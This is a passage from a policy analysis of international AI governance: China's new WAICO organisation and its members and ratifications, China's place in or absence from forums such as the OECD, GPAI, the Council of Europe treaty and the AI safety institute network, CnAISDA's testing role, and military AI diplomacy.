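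A minority of members could therefore pass a decision. Magliveras calculates the minimum as 13 of the original 29 members, but it should be 14, because at least 20 must attend and two-thirds of 20 is a little over 13. If all 38 signatories join, at least 26 must attend, and 18 of those 26 can pass a decision. If all 38 vote, a proposal needs 26 votes, so 13 members can block it.

The agreement needs only three ratifications to enter into force, and with three members, two would make a quorum. Magliveras warns that one vote could then carry a decision. A two-thirds majority of two members requires both, so this could happen only if the other member abstained and the Council did not count abstentions as votes. Magliveras is still right that two governments could run the organisation at first.

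Article 9 covers funding. Members pay annual contributions on a scale based on that of the Universal Postal Union, the UN's postal agency, which has ten classes of contributor plus one for the poorest countries. The Council may also consider how developed a country is and what it can afford. WAICO can earn money from its projects and accept gifts from other governments, companies and individuals, provided the Council approves and the money does not distort the organisation's aims.

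That condition will matter if Chinese AI companies become donors. A company could fund an organisation that introduces it to foreign customers and helps set the standards for its products. The Council could refuse the money, but a new organisation whose members are mostly poor may find that hard.

Any state can apply to join, and the Council decides on applications. A member can leave on a year's notice after paying what it owes.

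### Who has joined

| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30 or 31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Asia (SESEC counts Russia here) | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa (north to south) | Algeria, Senegal, Ethiopia, Cameroon, Kenya, Congo (Brazzaville), Zambia, Mozambique, Lesotho, South Africa | Sudan, Togo, Tanzania |
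| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that these 37 states have nearly half of the world's land and population. Their share of the population is closer to 40%, and more than two-fifths of those people live in China.

Africa has 13 of the 37 members, more than any region except Asia, and if the African members voted together they could block a decision even at full attendance. The membership list therefore does not support the claim that few African states joined. The claim still has some basis, because 13 is just under a quarter of Africa's 54 countries and the two most obvious absentees, Nigeria and Egypt, both support the G7's Hiroshima process.

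India is the most important absentee. It belongs to BRICS and is the only one of the SCO's ten members not on the WAICO list. Thailand is also missing, although its prime minister, Anutin Charnvirakul, spoke at the Shanghai opening and asked for help against online scams and human trafficking.

### Has the organisation started work?

WAICO exists only on paper. China's legislature voted on 6 November 2026 to ratify the agreement creating it, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Vesti's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (2026) reported that Russian Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin signed the decree accepting the agreement later that month and told the foreign ministry to notify China, which keeps the official record of ratifications.

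WAICO now has two of the three ratifications it needs, and there has been no public sign of a third. Клерк.ру reports that the agreement enters into force on 26 November, but it may have confused this with Russia's decree, which took effect that day.

The organisation was still settling its leadership in August, according to SESEC. On 9 November Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, said China would keep working to get it running, with a focus on capacity building and practical cooperation with the Global South. Guo did not mention safety in the remarks that Yicai published.

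After less than five months, the treaty has 38 signatures but only two known acceptances. The gap is understandable because many countries need their parliaments to approve a treaty, but it will be more of a problem if it lasts. Magliveras thinks the organisation's future will be "in the balance" if the number of ratifications does not grow substantially.

### Is WAICO a rival bloc?

There is some basis for that view. The list includes Russia, Iran and Cuba, which have been under American sanctions for years, but no member of the G7, the EU or the OECD. China has also presented the organisation as an answer to "exclusive" technology groups, by which it mainly means American ones.

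But many members also work with the other side:

| WAICO signatory | Other ties |
|---|---|
| Brazil | Guest at the G7's Évian summit; observer at the Hiroshima process meeting in Tokyo |
| Kenya | Guest at Évian; Hiroshima Friends Group; Finnish-led declaration on AI control |
| Kazakhstan | US-led AI Opportunity Partnership; Finnish-led declaration |
| South Africa | Finnish-led declaration |
| Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia | Sent ministers to the Hiroshima process meeting in Tokyo |
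| Vietnam | Hiroshima Friends Group |

Brazil and Indonesia are also negotiating to join the OECD.

Kazakhstan is the clearest case of a state signing up to both the AI Opportunity Partnership and WAICO. Zhaslan Madiyev, its deputy prime minister and minister for AI, signed the partnership in Washington in late June, according to Казахстанская правда's *Казахстан присоединился к AI Opportunity Partnership* (2026). He signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai about three weeks later.

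The American partnership is a joint statement, not a treaty. When Bulgaria decided to take part, 24 Chasa's *Присъединяваме се към инициатива на САЩ за сътрудничество в областта на AI* reported that its themes include computing power, chips, critical minerals and secure supply chains, and that 54 states had joined by October. More states have therefore joined Washington's initiative than Beijing's, though joining a statement carries fewer obligations than joining a treaty with annual dues.

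Kazakhstan's government said it joined WAICO to learn from other countries' experience, get help building its own abilities and narrow its technology gap, according to Zakon.kz's *Казахстан стал учредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества по искусственному интеллекту*. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev offered to host WAICO's regional office for Central Asia and proposed a "digital bridge" with China. Neither these goals nor Tokayev's proposals require Kazakhstan to refuse American chips.

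The Finnish-led declaration is more important for safety. President Alexander Stubb started it, and the European Commission and about 20 countries joined in September 2026, according to 72news.ru's *ЕК и 20 стран приняли декларацию о контроле над ИИ*. They asked AI companies to adopt safety protocols, mandatory testing and independent evaluation, so that AI does not threaten humanity's future. They also recommended that governments report incidents jointly, and that UN members consider an international institute to set standards for AI and oversee it.

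The countries that 72news.ru names include three WAICO members: Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa. Canada is the only G7 country named, and China is not named. The three WAICO members have therefore asked for more on safety than the WAICO agreement contains, and they could raise the same requests in the Council.

Most of these governments are trying to get what they can from both sides, so WAICO lacks the loyalty expected of a bloc. The two suppliers are still rivals, and a country that trains its officials on Chinese models and adopts Chinese standards will find it expensive to switch later, even if it never meant to choose between them.

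### Is it mainly for show?

Sceptics of WAICO can point to plenty of evidence. China wrote an agreement that needs only three ratifications, so it could open the organisation even if few signatories ratified. It has not announced a budget. The training and weather-warning systems Xi offered in July were Chinese national programmes, which China could run without a new organisation. The signing also brought China good publicity, since it took place the day before Xi's speech with the UN Secretary-General in the room.

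China's quick ratification is weak evidence of sincerity, because China proposed the organisation, hosts it and would have looked foolish if it had waited. Economic Daily's *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary in a Chinese state newspaper, nevertheless takes the ratification as proof. It also says AI governance is badly fragmented, which is true but an odd argument for adding another organisation.

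The better defence of WAICO comes from the countries that joined it. Cambodian Prime Minister Hun Manet wants developing countries to have wider access to advanced models and computing power. The G7 countries offer little of either, and the American order to Anthropic in June showed that even G7 members could not be certain of access to the best models. Guterres called WAICO a "natural development" of China's 2023 Initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), and said that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI on everyone's behalf.

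Guterres was a guest and had reason to be polite, but the need is real. By an earlier UN estimate, 118 countries take no part in the main discussions on AI governance. He also said in Shanghai that the UN would soon propose a fund for AI development, which suggests he did not expect WAICO to meet the need alone.

Both views can be right, since China gets prestige from WAICO even if the organisation does little, and the members may still get something useful. WAICO adds value for them if it offers something that China would not have given them bilaterally. A list of Chinese suppliers would not meet that standard, but a shared computing centre that members run through the Council would, as would a testing laboratory that a Kenyan or Indonesian regulator could use to check a Chinese model before adopting it.

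### What BRICS and the SCO say about AI

The BRICS leaders adopted a statement on the global governance of AI in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025, about three weeks before Li proposed WAICO. They wanted the UN at the centre of AI governance, respect for each country's laws and digital sovereignty, help for developing countries and more open-source cooperation. All of these positions are close to those in China's own texts.

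The statement reflected more than China's priorities. The leaders also called for protection against the unauthorised use of data by AI developers and for ways to pay rights holders fairly. Brazil, the host, was working on a law on the same subject, while developers everywhere, including in China, have an interest in cheap training data.

Magliveras mentions a suggestion that WAICO grew out of BRICS. The timing fits, but the membership fits less well. China, Russia, Brazil, South Africa, Ethiopia, Indonesia and Iran belong to both, while India, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates belong to BRICS but are not on SESEC's list of WAICO members. China would have needed India's agreement to build an AI organisation inside BRICS, but could found a separate one without it.

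The SCO's wording is closer to Beijing's. Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization* shows the leaders agreeing to coordinate "development strategies, governance rules, and technical standards", almost the same phrase used in Article 3 of the WAICO agreement. They base this coordination on respect for national sovereignty and want international regulation to keep "a balance between development and security". They also promise to encourage investment in AI, partly through the SCO's association of banks, and to support one another's AI projects on a voluntary basis.

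On safety, they agree to develop "safe and responsible AI" and trustworthy systems. This language is very general. It is notable mainly because India accepted it, along with the phrase about rules and standards, but then stayed out of the organisation that China founded to put that phrase into practice. India seems to have little objection to the principles, so it may object to an institution based in Shanghai.

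### What the G20 kept and what it left out

China has a harder time getting its way in the G20, because the group includes the United States and the other G7 countries and its leaders normally adopt texts by consensus. The G20 is also where China first accepted general principles on AI together with the G7.

At Osaka in June 2019, the G20 leaders welcomed non-binding AI principles taken from the OECD. The principles ask developers and users of AI to respect "the rule of law, human rights and democratic values", and say that systems should be robust, secure and safe throughout their life. China accepted the principles four years before the G7 adopted the Hiroshima code, which contains similar political language. So the words "democratic values" need not keep China out of an agreement, at least when the text is voluntary and China takes part in negotiating it.

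The G20 principles are now dated, however. In 2024 the OECD added to its own version that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down an AI system that behaves badly, but the G20's 2019 text has no such provision. Since 2019, China has made human control a theme of its diplomacy, so it could support that addition without much difficulty.

Later G20 texts moved towards some of China's priorities, but in weaker language. In New Delhi in 2023, the leaders favoured a "pro-innovation" approach to governing AI that takes the risks into account. In Rio de Janeiro in November 2024, they called for capacity building in developing countries and recognised the UN's role in AI cooperation "alongside other existing fora". The G20, which had to satisfy Washington, thus treated the UN as one forum among several, while Beijing considers it the main channel.

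American resistance does not explain every difference. Brazil and India, which hosted those summits, wanted help for developing countries too, and European governments also support a role for the UN. Still, China's requests for training and wider access get into G20 texts fairly easily because the United States gives up little by accepting them, while anything that gives one institution authority over AI is harder to agree on.

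The United States then stayed away from the G20 summit in Johannesburg in November 2025, and the other leaders adopted a declaration without it. The G20 had temporarily become another group that could act without US agreement.

### Gyeongju and Shenzhen

APEC is a more recent test, with the Trump administration taking part. Its 21 members include China, the United States, Japan, Canada and Russia, and it also works by consensus. Its texts refer to "economies" instead of countries because Taiwan and Hong Kong are members, so China's usual language about state sovereignty is awkward to use there.

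At Gyeongju in 2025, APEC leaders endorsed an AI initiative for 2026 to 2030. It promotes AI for economic growth, capacity building so that more people benefit, and investment in AI infrastructure. The growth and infrastructure goals suit the Trump administration, while capacity building suits China and the poorer members. Xi promoted WAICO at the same summit. The leaders did not adopt his proposal, but six APEC members, including Indonesia, Malaysia and Vietnam, are now in WAICO.

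China hosted APEC in 2026. The host prepares the first drafts and chairs the talks, so Beijing had its best chance in years to get its ideas on AI into a text that the United States would also have to accept. But the leaders' text from Shenzhen that November has only a brief passage on AI, although China had published a keynote, a chair's statement, an agents initiative and a cooperation plan on the subject within days in July. China settles for much less in texts that need US agreement than it proposes on its own.

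China may not have pushed very hard. As host it needed an agreed text, and a long dispute over AI could have put the rest of the declaration at risk. It also needed APEC's approval less once it had its own organisation. Either way, the Gyeongju initiative's language on capacity building is acceptable to both governments and commits neither to anything on frontier models.

### The G20 in Miami

The United States holds the G20 presidency in 2026. In December 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the leaders would meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026. He named three themes: fewer regulatory burdens, affordable and secure energy supply chains, and "pioneering new technologies and innovations". AI fits under the third theme, but Washington is unlikely to propose new duties for developers given the first.

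China will have a say in any joint text. Rubio also said that the United States would not invite South Africa, which chaired the G20 the year before and has since signed the WAICO agreement. If the United States keeps to that plan, South Africa will have no say in the text.

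## Which forums is China outside, and who made that choice?

China is outside the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI, the Council of Europe's AI treaty, the international network of AI safety institutes and Pax Silica. The reasons differ. The United States designed Pax Silica for allies and partners. The OECD lets any interested government apply to adopt its AI principles, but China has not done so. The institute network has never explained why it started without China.

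### The OECD and the Global Partnership

China has been a "key partner" of the OECD since 2007 but has never applied to join. An application would probably fail, because every member would have to agree and the organisation expects newcomers to be committed to democracy and open markets.

The OECD's AI principles are easier to adopt. Egypt and Saudi Arabia have formally adhered to them, so a government need not be democratic or belong to the OECD. China accepted a very similar text in the G20 in 2019, but there is no public sign that it has asked to adhere to the OECD's version. If China adhered, its developers would meet the OECD's rule on where a company must be based and could file reports under the Hiroshima process. Beijing may dislike adopting a text that OECD members can revise without its vote, as they did in 2024.

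By staying out, China has lost influence over how basic terms are defined. The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe treaty both define an AI system much as the OECD does, so a Chinese company selling in Europe has to work with a definition China did not help write. The OECD also gets no reports from Chinese companies, which publish many of the best open-weight models.

Canada and France devised the Global Partnership on AI, which fourteen countries and the EU founded in 2020 to bring governments and experts together on the responsible use of AI. American officials said they were joining partly to offer a democratic alternative to China's use of the technology, so China's absence was not simply an oversight. The partnership merged with the OECD's AI work in 2024, and new members must now accept the OECD principles. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia belong to the partnership and have also signed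 the WAICO agreement.

### The Council of Europe treaty

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. In May 2024 it adopted the first binding international treaty on AI. Governments that ratify the treaty must ensure that public authorities, and companies acting for them, use AI in ways that respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The treaty does not cover national defence, and governments may also exempt national security.

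Eleven countries from outside the Council of Europe helped to write its AI treaty, including the United States, Canada, Japan, Argentina and Peru. The Council had opened the talks to interested non-European states that shared its values and aims. China would have struggled to meet that condition, but there is no public record that it tried to join. It cannot sign now, because only member states, the EU and the countries that took part in the drafting may do so. Any other state must wait until the treaty is in force and then needs an invitation, which all the parties must approve.

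China probably doesn't much regret being outside the treaty, since other governments could use it to question how Chinese authorities treat their own citizens. China's absence also matters little for frontier safety, because the treaty does not require developers to test their models for risks from weapons, hacking or loss of control.

### The network of institutes

China's absence from the network of AI safety institutes matters more. The network's founding members, which met in San Francisco in November 2024, were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Some Chinese experts joined individual meetings there, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025). DigiChina reports three guesses about why China was not a member. China's bureaucracy may have been too slow to set up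 an institute, the organisers may have wanted only like-minded partners, or Chinese officials may have feared announcing an institute and then not being invited.

The lack of an institute cannot fully explain why China is outside the network. France was a founding member but announced its own institute only in January 2025, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). China presented its counterpart a month later and is still not a member. But India, which also announced an institute in January 2025, is not a member either, and the AI Security Institute (2026), the British member, lists the same ten members as at the start. The network may therefore have stopped growing for reasons unrelated to China.

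The members most likely never invited China, though neither side has confirmed this. ChinaTalk's *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* argues that despite its talk about the UN, China has shown a clear preference for keeping a seat in small groups led by Western countries, so Beijing is unlikely to have turned down an invitation.

In late 2025 the network's members dropped "safety" from its name. It is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain coordinates it, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Members compare testing methods and run joint exercises. In a 2025 exercise led by Singapore, they tested models' safeguards in ten languages, including Mandarin and Cantonese, but no institute from mainland China took part. China therefore missed a chance to shape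 methods that others may adopt, and the network went without mainland testers who know how Chinese users try to get around a model's safeguards.

Membership does not guarantee access to models, however. In 2026 the Trump administration asked American developers not to share new models with the British institute before release, then reversed that decision, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Since Washington hesitated even over Britain, it would be very unlikely to let a Chinese member test unreleased American models.

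### Pax Silica

Pax Silica covers supply chains for chips, AI and critical minerals, not model safety. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) describes it as a way to improve coordination among "trusted allies and partners". The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* says its aim is to set a political and material perimeter around the semiconductor sector. Washington therefore chose to exclude China.

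Being outside the group hurts China mainly commercially. Tanner and colleagues describe an American plan to certify where chips, AI equipment and minerals come from and to speed up their shipment, starting with a pilot in Panama's ports. Suppliers outside such a scheme could be at a disadvantage. The group also lacks a supplier that is hard to replace, because the mining and refining of raw materials for chips are concentrated in China and a few other countries.

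George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Fortune (2026) that WAICO can be viewed as China's answer to Pax Silica. That may describe how Beijing uses the organisation now, but China proposed WAICO more than four months before Pax Silica began, so the idea can't have started as a response to it. Kazakhstan has joined both.

| Forum | Why China is outside | What joining would take |
|---|---|---|
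| OECD | It has never applied | Agreement of every member |
| OECD AI principles | It has not adhered | A formal request |
| Global Partnership on AI | The founders wanted a group of democracies | Acceptance of the OECD principles and the members' consent |
| Council of Europe treaty | It took no part in the drafting | Entry into force, then an invitation |
| Institute network | Probably not invited | The members' consent |
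| Pax Silica | Excluded by design | A change of American policy |

### How China got CnAISDA

The push for a Chinese AI safety institute came largely from well-connected experts. Singer and colleagues trace it to the Bletchley summit of November 2023, where Britain and the United States announced their institutes. In June 2024, several Chinese panellists at a Beijing conference welcomed the idea of a Chinese institute. A month later, the Communist Party's leadership called for a system to supervise AI safety but did not specify which risks it meant.

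Several groups then competed for the role. Institutes opened in Beijing and Shanghai, and websites appeared that claimed to represent a national body. The government avoided choosing between them. When CnAISDA was launched in Paris in February 2025, it was a network of eight existing institutions:

- Tsinghua University and Peking University;
- the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences;
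- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI);
- the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute;
- two bodies linked to the industry ministry: the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID) and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT).

Its contact address is at Tsinghua. Its best-known figures are Andrew Yao, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist; Xue Lan, who advises China's cabinet; and Fu Ying, a former deputy foreign minister.

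AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that Fu has said CnAISDA has government support, and that a National Development and Reform Commission official has publicly confirmed this. Its legal status is otherwise unclear. This ambiguity helps Beijing because CnAISDA can speak for China abroad without committing any ministry to what it says.

CnAISDA's English name puts safety before development, while its Chinese name reverses the order, which suggests the same caution. The document it presented in Paris also differs slightly between the languages. The English text proposes "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that could pose catastrophic or existential risks. The Chinese text calls only for early warning and does not mention thresholds, the subject on which China had held back in Seoul nine months earlier.

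### What it does and does not test

CnAISDA does not test models itself. In late 2025 it still had no staff or budget of its own, according to AI Frontiers.

| | CnAISDA | UK AI Security Institute | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Network of eight institutions | Government body | Part of the Commerce Department |
| Resources | No staff or budget of its own in late 2025 | Over 100 staff and £50 million a year, as of mid-2025 | Government staff |
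| Tests frontier models? | No, but some members do | Yes | Yes |
| Access before release | None known | Voluntary agreements with developers | Voluntary agreements with developers |
| Power to stop a release | None | None | None |

The British and American institutes therefore have no more legal power over developers than CnAISDA has. Their advantage is that they have their own testers and companies give them access to their models. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said in the autumn of 2026 that the British institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

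Two of CnAISDA's members do much of the relevant testing in China. In July 2025 CAICT published results for 15 models that write code, from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. It rated two high risk and nine medium risk. But most of the results are anonymous, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, so users cannot tell which models to avoid.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory is more open about its methods. In July 2025 it published a framework for managing frontier risks, produced with Concordia AI, and an analysis of Chinese and foreign models. The analysis covered strategic deception and help with weapons, among other risks, and used Inspect, testing software from the British institute. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), Paul Triolo judges the laboratory perhaps the most technically capable evaluator in China, but sees a conflict of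 interest because it builds frontier models and could be asked to judge its competitors'. There is little public evidence that it can demand access to a company's model before release.

### How Chinese experts take part anyway

Chinese scientists have helped to write the *International AI Safety Report*, which Britain commissioned after the Bletchley summit and which is led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. For the first edition, in January 2025, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences sat on the advisory panel, Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua was a senior adviser, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI was one of the writers. The second edition involved more than 100 experts and over 30 countries and international organisations, according to Liu and Yuan (2026), in *Bengio Leads 2026 International AI Safety Report*. Rivals can work on the report together more easily because it reviews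 evidence and doesn't commit governments to anything.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety, meetings of Chinese and Western scientists that Yao helps to convene, have made bolder proposals. IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* describes BAAI as closely involved. In Beijing in March 2024, the scientists proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval, helping to build weapons of mass destruction, and deceiving its developers. China's national safety framework now warns about most of these dangers. Several of the Chinese participants also advise the government, so the scientists may have influenced the framework, but this doesn't prove that they did.

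Xue and Zhang also sat on the committee that drafted the 2025 Singapore Consensus, in which more than 100 experts set out priorities for technical safety research. China has a similar forum of its own, the World Internet Conference, a Chinese organisation with close ties to the Cyberspace Administration. According to Concordia AI, experts there have proposed shared testing tools, cross-border warnings and emergency procedures that could include halting a model's deployment. The conference lists Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, as a contributor.

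Unofficial US–China meetings cover more sensitive topics. Fu's research centre at Tsinghua and the Brookings Institution in Washington have discussed AI and national security since 2019. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) lists a 2026 report on the danger from non-state actors among the results of these talks. In a more public exchange in April 2026, Zeng and Xue joined the American senator Bernie Sanders on a panel, where Zeng said there was no practical way yet to make superintelligence safe enough, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026).

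These contacts have produced shared descriptions of the risks and a fair amount of personal trust, but they do not authorize Chinese experts to make commitments for Beijing. They also involve the same few people repeatedly. If Yao, Xue, Zeng and Fu lost influence at home, much of the contact could end.

### Have Chinese and G7 institutes tested anything together?

There is no public record of a joint test between a CnAISDA member and an institute from a G7 country. The closest case is Singapore's work with BAAI on red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Singapore belongs to the network but not to the G7.

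Britain has gone further than other G7 members in talking to China. Singer and colleagues report that Britain's AI institute has contacted Chinese organisations. On 20 May 2025 the two governments held their first official dialogue on AI, in Beijing. The foreign ministry's arms control department led the Chinese delegation, and the Foreign Office led the British one. China's summary mentions "healthy, safe, and orderly development" and help for poorer countries. Soon afterwards, Concordia AI noted in its newsletter, AI Safety in China, that Britain had published no summary, and said it could not confirm whether the two sides had discussed frontier risks.

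In July 2026 CnAISDA held a closed meeting in Shanghai on how to test frontier AI and recognise one another's standards. More than 70 people came, including members of conference delegations from Britain, the United States, Singapore and South Korea, according to the Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026). The organisers do not say whether any of them worked for a government institute, and they announced no joint project.

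Americans face an extra obstacle because in March 2025 the US government put BAAI on its Entity List, which restricts transfers of American technology. Ordinary conversation is still legal, but AI Frontiers notes that the limits on technical AI work are unclear. A cautious lawyer might well advise an American tester against working with BAAI.

### Should the network let China in?

Supporters of cooperation argue that the institutes are trying to measure dangers that could come from a Chinese lab as easily as an American one. Triolo writes that testing increasingly autonomous systems will require common methods and shared benchmarks, whatever country the systems come from. *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier* (Singer, 2024) makes a similar case to the British government, calling AI safety one of the few openings for cooperation with Beijing.

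The most serious objection is that safety work can leak dangerous know-how. A good test of whether a model can help make a nerve agent contains information useful for making one, and a good hacking test reveals which attacks the testers consider possible. Asia Society reports that American laboratories assess nuclear risks from Anthropic's models in a Top Secret setting, and that the threshold for advanced hacking ability under the June 2026 presidential order is to be classified too. In September 2026, three US agencies also accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by training on their output, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. China called the accusation groundless.

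The institutes could deal with much of this by limiting what they share. Britain and Canada, which trust each other, exchange information on frontier risks and are exploring coordinated tests and staff exchanges, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). China could take part without such close cooperation. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) want the two powers to exchange technical good practice but not access to American models. The alleged copying is also a weak argument against such an exchange, because anyone who can use a model can copy its output without belonging to the network.

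However, if members kept every weapons and hacking test to themselves, they would exclude China from work on the risks that both sides find easiest to agree on.

Critics also doubt that Chinese evaluators could report freely. CAICT answers to a ministry whose job includes promoting the industry, and CCID also serves the military industry. Alvin Graylin, writing with Triolo, says that DeepSeek is now partly state-owned, so a state-backed tester may have to judge it. Graylin also describes the sceptics' fear that cooperation would make Chinese censorship look respectable.

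American testers also face political pressure. The White House forced out CAISI's new head after four days in April 2026, and two months later officials reportedly told the centre to pause publication of its evaluations. But the United States also has private evaluators that can criticise the government, while China has few groups like Concordia AI, which publishes unflattering results about Chinese models. The censorship problem is easier to solve, since the members could restrict joint work to weapons, hacking and loss of control.

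Some opponents think the effort is pointless. McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, expects Beijing not to negotiate in good faith and recommends only a narrow dialogue, backed by maximum pressure through export controls. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, told Fox News that "we don't have trust and we can't verify" (Associated Press, *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation*, 2026). Sacks was talking about a promise to slow down AI development, which would be hard to check. A test result on an open-weight model is much easier to check, because anyone with enough computing power can download the model and repeat the test.

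Graylin accepts that the sceptics are right about Beijing's motives but thinks cooperation could still be worthwhile. He cites the precedent of the 1972 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union set rules to prevent incidents between their navies, even though both expected to remain enemies.

Full membership is probably too much to ask for now, but the network could instead invite the Shanghai AI Laboratory to join a single exercise on an open-weight Chinese model. There would be no secret test questions, and all participants would agree beforehand to publish their results. The laboratory already uses the British software. If it then withheld an embarrassing result, the other institutes would still have their own results and would have learned something about how independent the laboratory is.

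## What has China accepted on military AI and in direct talks with Washington?

China has endorsed broad principles for military AI, and it agrees with the United States that people must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. It has stayed out of more detailed agreements, and it wants to ban only autonomous weapons of a kind that few armies would want. In 2026 it began a dialogue with Washington on advanced AI. The two governments plan to warn each other of serious incidents but have not published rules for doing so.

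### Three summits on military AI

The AI summits from Bletchley to New Delhi mostly dealt with civilian uses. Governments discuss military uses in a separate series, Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started at The Hague in February 2023. About 60 governments, including China and the United States, endorsed a call to action there. They agreed that armed forces should use AI in line with international law and that people should remain responsible for the decisions, but the call did not restrict any weapon.

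The United States presented its own text at the same summit, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. By late 2024, 58 governments had endorsed it, including the whole G7 but not China. Under the declaration, which is voluntary, endorsers should review new weapons for compliance with the law, test them rigorously, train the people who use them, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

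China could accept much of this. In a 2021 paper for a UN arms control conference, it asked for human control over weapons that use AI. It had also warned major powers against using the technology to seek absolute military advantage, so joining a declaration that the United States had written and was collecting endorsements for would have been awkward. Its absence is therefore only weak evidence that it objects to the safeguards.

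China's refusal to endorse the text of the second REAIM summit, held in Seoul in September 2024, is harder to explain in this way because the United States was not the host. China sent a delegation, but did not join the roughly 60 governments, again including the United States, that endorsed the "Blueprint for Action". The blueprint had more practical detail than the call from The Hague, and Reuters reported that it also covered human control over the use of nuclear weapons. China had also attended the civilian AI summit in Seoul four months earlier without joining the ministerial statement.

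At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final text. Canada, France, Germany and the UK endorsed it, but China and the United States did not. The text, which was still voluntary, affirmed that people are responsible for weapons that use AI and encouraged clear chains of command. The American position had changed more than the Chinese one, since Washington had endorsed both earlier texts. Each country may have been reluctant to accept even a mild commitment that the other had refused.

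### Which autonomous weapons would China ban?

In 2018 China told a UN meeting in Geneva that it supported a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. It did not ask for a ban on developing them. It has since divided autonomous weapons into "acceptable" and "unacceptable" ones and wants to prohibit only the second kind. To count as unacceptable, a weapon must have at least these five features:

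1. it is lethal;
2. no person intervenes or has control at any point while it carries out its task;
3. nobody can stop it once it has started;
4. it kills regardless of the conditions or the target;
5. it learns from its surroundings and develops abilities beyond what people expected.

A drone that chooses and attacks its own targets would not meet this definition if its operator could call it back or if it could distinguish a tank from a bus. Few commanders would want a weapon that they could not stop and that might attack their own troops, so China could sign a ban on these terms and give up very little.

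This helps to explain how China votes at the UN. The General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, by 152 votes to four. The resolution expressed concern about such weapons and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. China abstained, while all G7 countries voted in favour.

China prefers to discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, an arms control treaty whose members decide by consensus, so it can block a definition it dislikes. In the General Assembly, a majority could adopt a much wider definition that covers weapons China is developing. By abstaining, China avoided endorsing the Assembly process without opposing a cause it says it supports.

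The Assembly adopted further resolutions in 2024 and 2025, and China did not vote against either. The United States supported the 2024 resolution but joined Russia in opposing the 2025 one, which the other six G7 countries supported. China's 2025 vote was therefore closer to theirs than the US vote was. The G7 had never fully agreed on the substance. France, Germany and Italy want to prohibit weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war and regulate the rest, while Washington has long preferred voluntary standards.

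### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Chinese and American officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but issued no joint statement. The Carnegie Endowment explains that the American side brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while the Chinese side brought foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls.

Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that the Chinese delegation included the science ministry, the economic planning agency, the internet regulator and the industry ministry in supporting roles. Beijing seems to have used the talks partly to steady relations with Washington, as it had done with earlier talks on climate change. Asia Society is more critical of both governments. It says the channel, which diplomats and White House staff ran, did not survive the change of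 US president because of the familiar gap between expertise and authority.

The two countries did reach one agreement in 2024. Meeting in Lima that November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They did not sign a joint document, but each government included the point in its published account of the meeting. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar pledge in 2022, and American officials had publicly asked China and Russia to match it.

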